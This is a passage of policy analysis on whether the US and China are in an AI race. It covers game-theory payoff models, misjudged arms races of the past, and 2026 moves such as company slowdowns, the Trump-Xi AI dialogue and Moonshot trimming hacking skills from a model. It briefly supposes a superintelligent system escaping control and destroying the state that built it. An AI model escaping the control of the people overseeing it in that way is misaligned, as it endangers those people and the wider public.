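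In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. Several cities might race to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, but if the horses are full of soldiers, the first city to succeed is the first to fall. The fact that companies are building AI quickly therefore does not prove that speed is in their interest, or that they would refuse an offer to slow down together.

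Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the same reply to states. They start by assuming, as supporters of racing do, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control. Even if the system obeyed, the few people who commanded it could overpower the rest of their country.

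Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

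The threshold is this low only because, in the example, a state that holds back alone is just 1 point worse off than if both race. But Katzke and Futerman treat being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case for any state. If holding back alone were as much worse than mutual racing as mutual restraint is better, its payoff would be −8 and the threshold would rise to 53 per cent. Their reply therefore shows that restraint could be stable, but not that weak inspections would be enough.

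They also describe a case in which a government would race despite the danger. It thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it would consider as disastrous as loss of control, whatever followed. Racing therefore looks safer, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster rather than 20. If the government's estimate for China fell below 10 per cent, it would prefer to hold back.

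Winning an AI race may also bring less advantage than supporters of racing believe. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a state that came second would suffer a setback but would not be conquered, so governments would have less reason to accept a large risk to come first.

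### Both sides must believe in the danger

The assurance game describes how governments should choose if uncontrolled AI is as dangerous as Grace fears. But governments will act on what they believe, and one that dismisses the danger may still see a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues modelled this as a choice between pausing and racing, and assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the harm a state expects from losing control, on the same scale. The outcome depends on how large each state thinks *C* is.

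| How the two states see the choice | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Each would rather pause, whatever the other does | Both pause |
| Each would pause if it expected the other to pause | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| The leader fears catastrophe, but the follower sees a chance to overtake | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe | Both race |

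A simpler calculation than theirs shows how much a state's estimate of the risk matters. Suppose a state is sure it would win a race, and counts a safe win as 1, life without superintelligence as 0 and a catastrophe as −*C*. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is worse than life without superintelligence once *C* is above about 5.7. If it puts the risk at only 1 per cent, *C* must be above 99. Two governments that agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore disagree about whether to race because they disagree about how likely it is.

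In Roussel and colleagues' model, near-equality makes a race more dangerous because each state can hope to win by cutting corners. The claim that states agree to limits only at parity treats equality as helpful instead, but it concerns a different problem, which is finding a fair bargain. Parity makes such a bargain easier to find, but it also makes cheating on it more likely to succeed.

Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone shows it is safe. This is evidence about experts and the American public, who do not decide whether their governments race. Neither source measures opinion in Beijing. Even Roussel and colleagues see limited room for a moratorium at present.

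Some people who believe in the danger still favor racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly for safety, because a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to slow down at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan depends on China not attacking first and on the American government using its lead for safety. They see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration. Aschenbrenner's reasoning also resembles that of Grace's sprinter, who expects to run more carefully than Bob.

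### Racing against rivals who were not racing

If a government's choice depends on what it thinks its rival is doing, a wrong estimate can start a race by itself. Haydn Belfield, who studies global risks, gives two examples in *Are you really in a race?* (2022).

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission the year before. But in 1942 German officials decided against a large bomb project because they did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war. That same year, the United States began building its enormous factories for bomb material. By late 1944 American investigators in Europe had evidence that there was no German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the American laboratory at Los Alamos,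 but almost all his colleagues stayed.

The second mistake followed the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957. A committee reporting to President Eisenhower warned that the Soviet Union might soon be far ahead in long-range missiles. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union decided in 1958 not to build a large missile force. The supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 election, and some air force officers believed the Soviets had hundreds of missiles. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four, and the United States already had several times as many.

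Neither programme stopped when the mistake was discovered. The United States used its bombs against Japan, and it deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by the end of the decade it had more land-based missiles than the United States. Americans had been wrong about the missile gap in 1960, but their response helped to create the race they feared.

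Two examples cannot show how often such mistakes happen, and officials have also underestimated rivals, as General Groves did with the Soviet atomic bomb. The examples are a good reason to spend money finding out what a rival is doing. In Katzke and Futerman's example, reliable evidence that cut the estimate of China's chances from 20 to 5 per cent would reverse the American decision.

### What the American and Chinese governments want

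Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, thinks Americans are making a similar mistake about China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he argued that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of his co-authors, traces who promoted it. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Companies have since cited China to oppose safety laws, win military contracts and ask for faster approval of data centres.

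A claim isn't false just because a company profits from it, so evidence from China is more useful. Transformer reports that the government's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about using AI throughout the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also had not gathered the country's compute into one project. China has so few advanced chips that it would probably have to do this to race for superintelligence.

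This evidence best supports the narrow claim that by early 2026 China's leaders had not publicly made superintelligence a national goal. Published plans would not mention a secret programme, as the Soviet biological programme showed, although an AI project large enough to lead the world would be harder to hide. Beijing could also increase its support for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, whose leaders say they want to build AGI.

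American aims are less consistent than the speeches suggest. Under President Biden, some officials believed that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage, so they tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that premise. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China makes sense as a way to win customers, but not as a way to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

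The two governments are therefore certainly competing for markets, prestige and military uses of AI, but it is not well established that both are racing to build superintelligence. A Lowy Institute commentary objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line and a decisive winner. In competition over exports or factories, the country in second place can catch up later, so it has less reason to take extreme risks. Several of the companies, however, say that they are trying to build superintelligence and are spending accordingly.

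Talk of a race can also make one more likely. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance.

### Words and costly acts in 2026

Governments that doubt each other's aims can learn more from acts than from statements, provided that the acts would require a large sacrifice from a state that meant to race. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is willing to hold back. Suppose also that a willing rival would make a friendly statement 95 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 80 per cent of the time, because the statement requires little sacrifice. Hearing it should raise the government's estimate only to 54 per cent. If a willing rival would take some step that requires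 a large sacrifice 40 per cent of the time and an unwilling one only 5 per cent, seeing that step should raise the estimate from 50 to 89 per cent.

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also announced one at his own company. Altman said that OpenAI would scale back its development too, and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". A company that really slowed down could lose customers to a faster competitor. Its slowdown would also be evidence against the claim that nobody can slow down without an agreement, particularly at Anthropic, which only months earlier had given up its promise to pause. But outsiders can rarely tell how fast a company would otherwise have gone. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually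 pull ahead, which leaves a reason to speed up again.

Later that month Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington. Xi said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

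These commitments require almost no sacrifice. Neither country gave up a model, a chip or a training run, and either can stop attending. The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November, but a meeting would be weak evidence of restraint, since a state that intended to race could attend just as easily. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An agreed list of reportable incidents would be more informative, because each government would have to admit to failures it might prefer to hide.

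A Chinese official could find support for either view of American intentions in Trump's remarks in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The American ban on renting chips to Chinese developers abroad, imposed the same month, cost American companies business, but it was meant to hold China back, not to limit the United States.

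The clearest case of a developer giving up a useful capability came from the Chinese company Moonshot, which removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot weakened an ability that customers and armed forces value, without a treaty and while competing with stronger American models. If nobody could hold back alone, we would expect Moonshot to have kept the full ability.

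Moonshot gave up little, however. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one was still much better at hacking. In November Moonshot published the model's weights, so it can never recall the model, and anyone with enough chips can train the missing skills back in. The decision was also one company's, so it shows little about what the Chinese government would give up.
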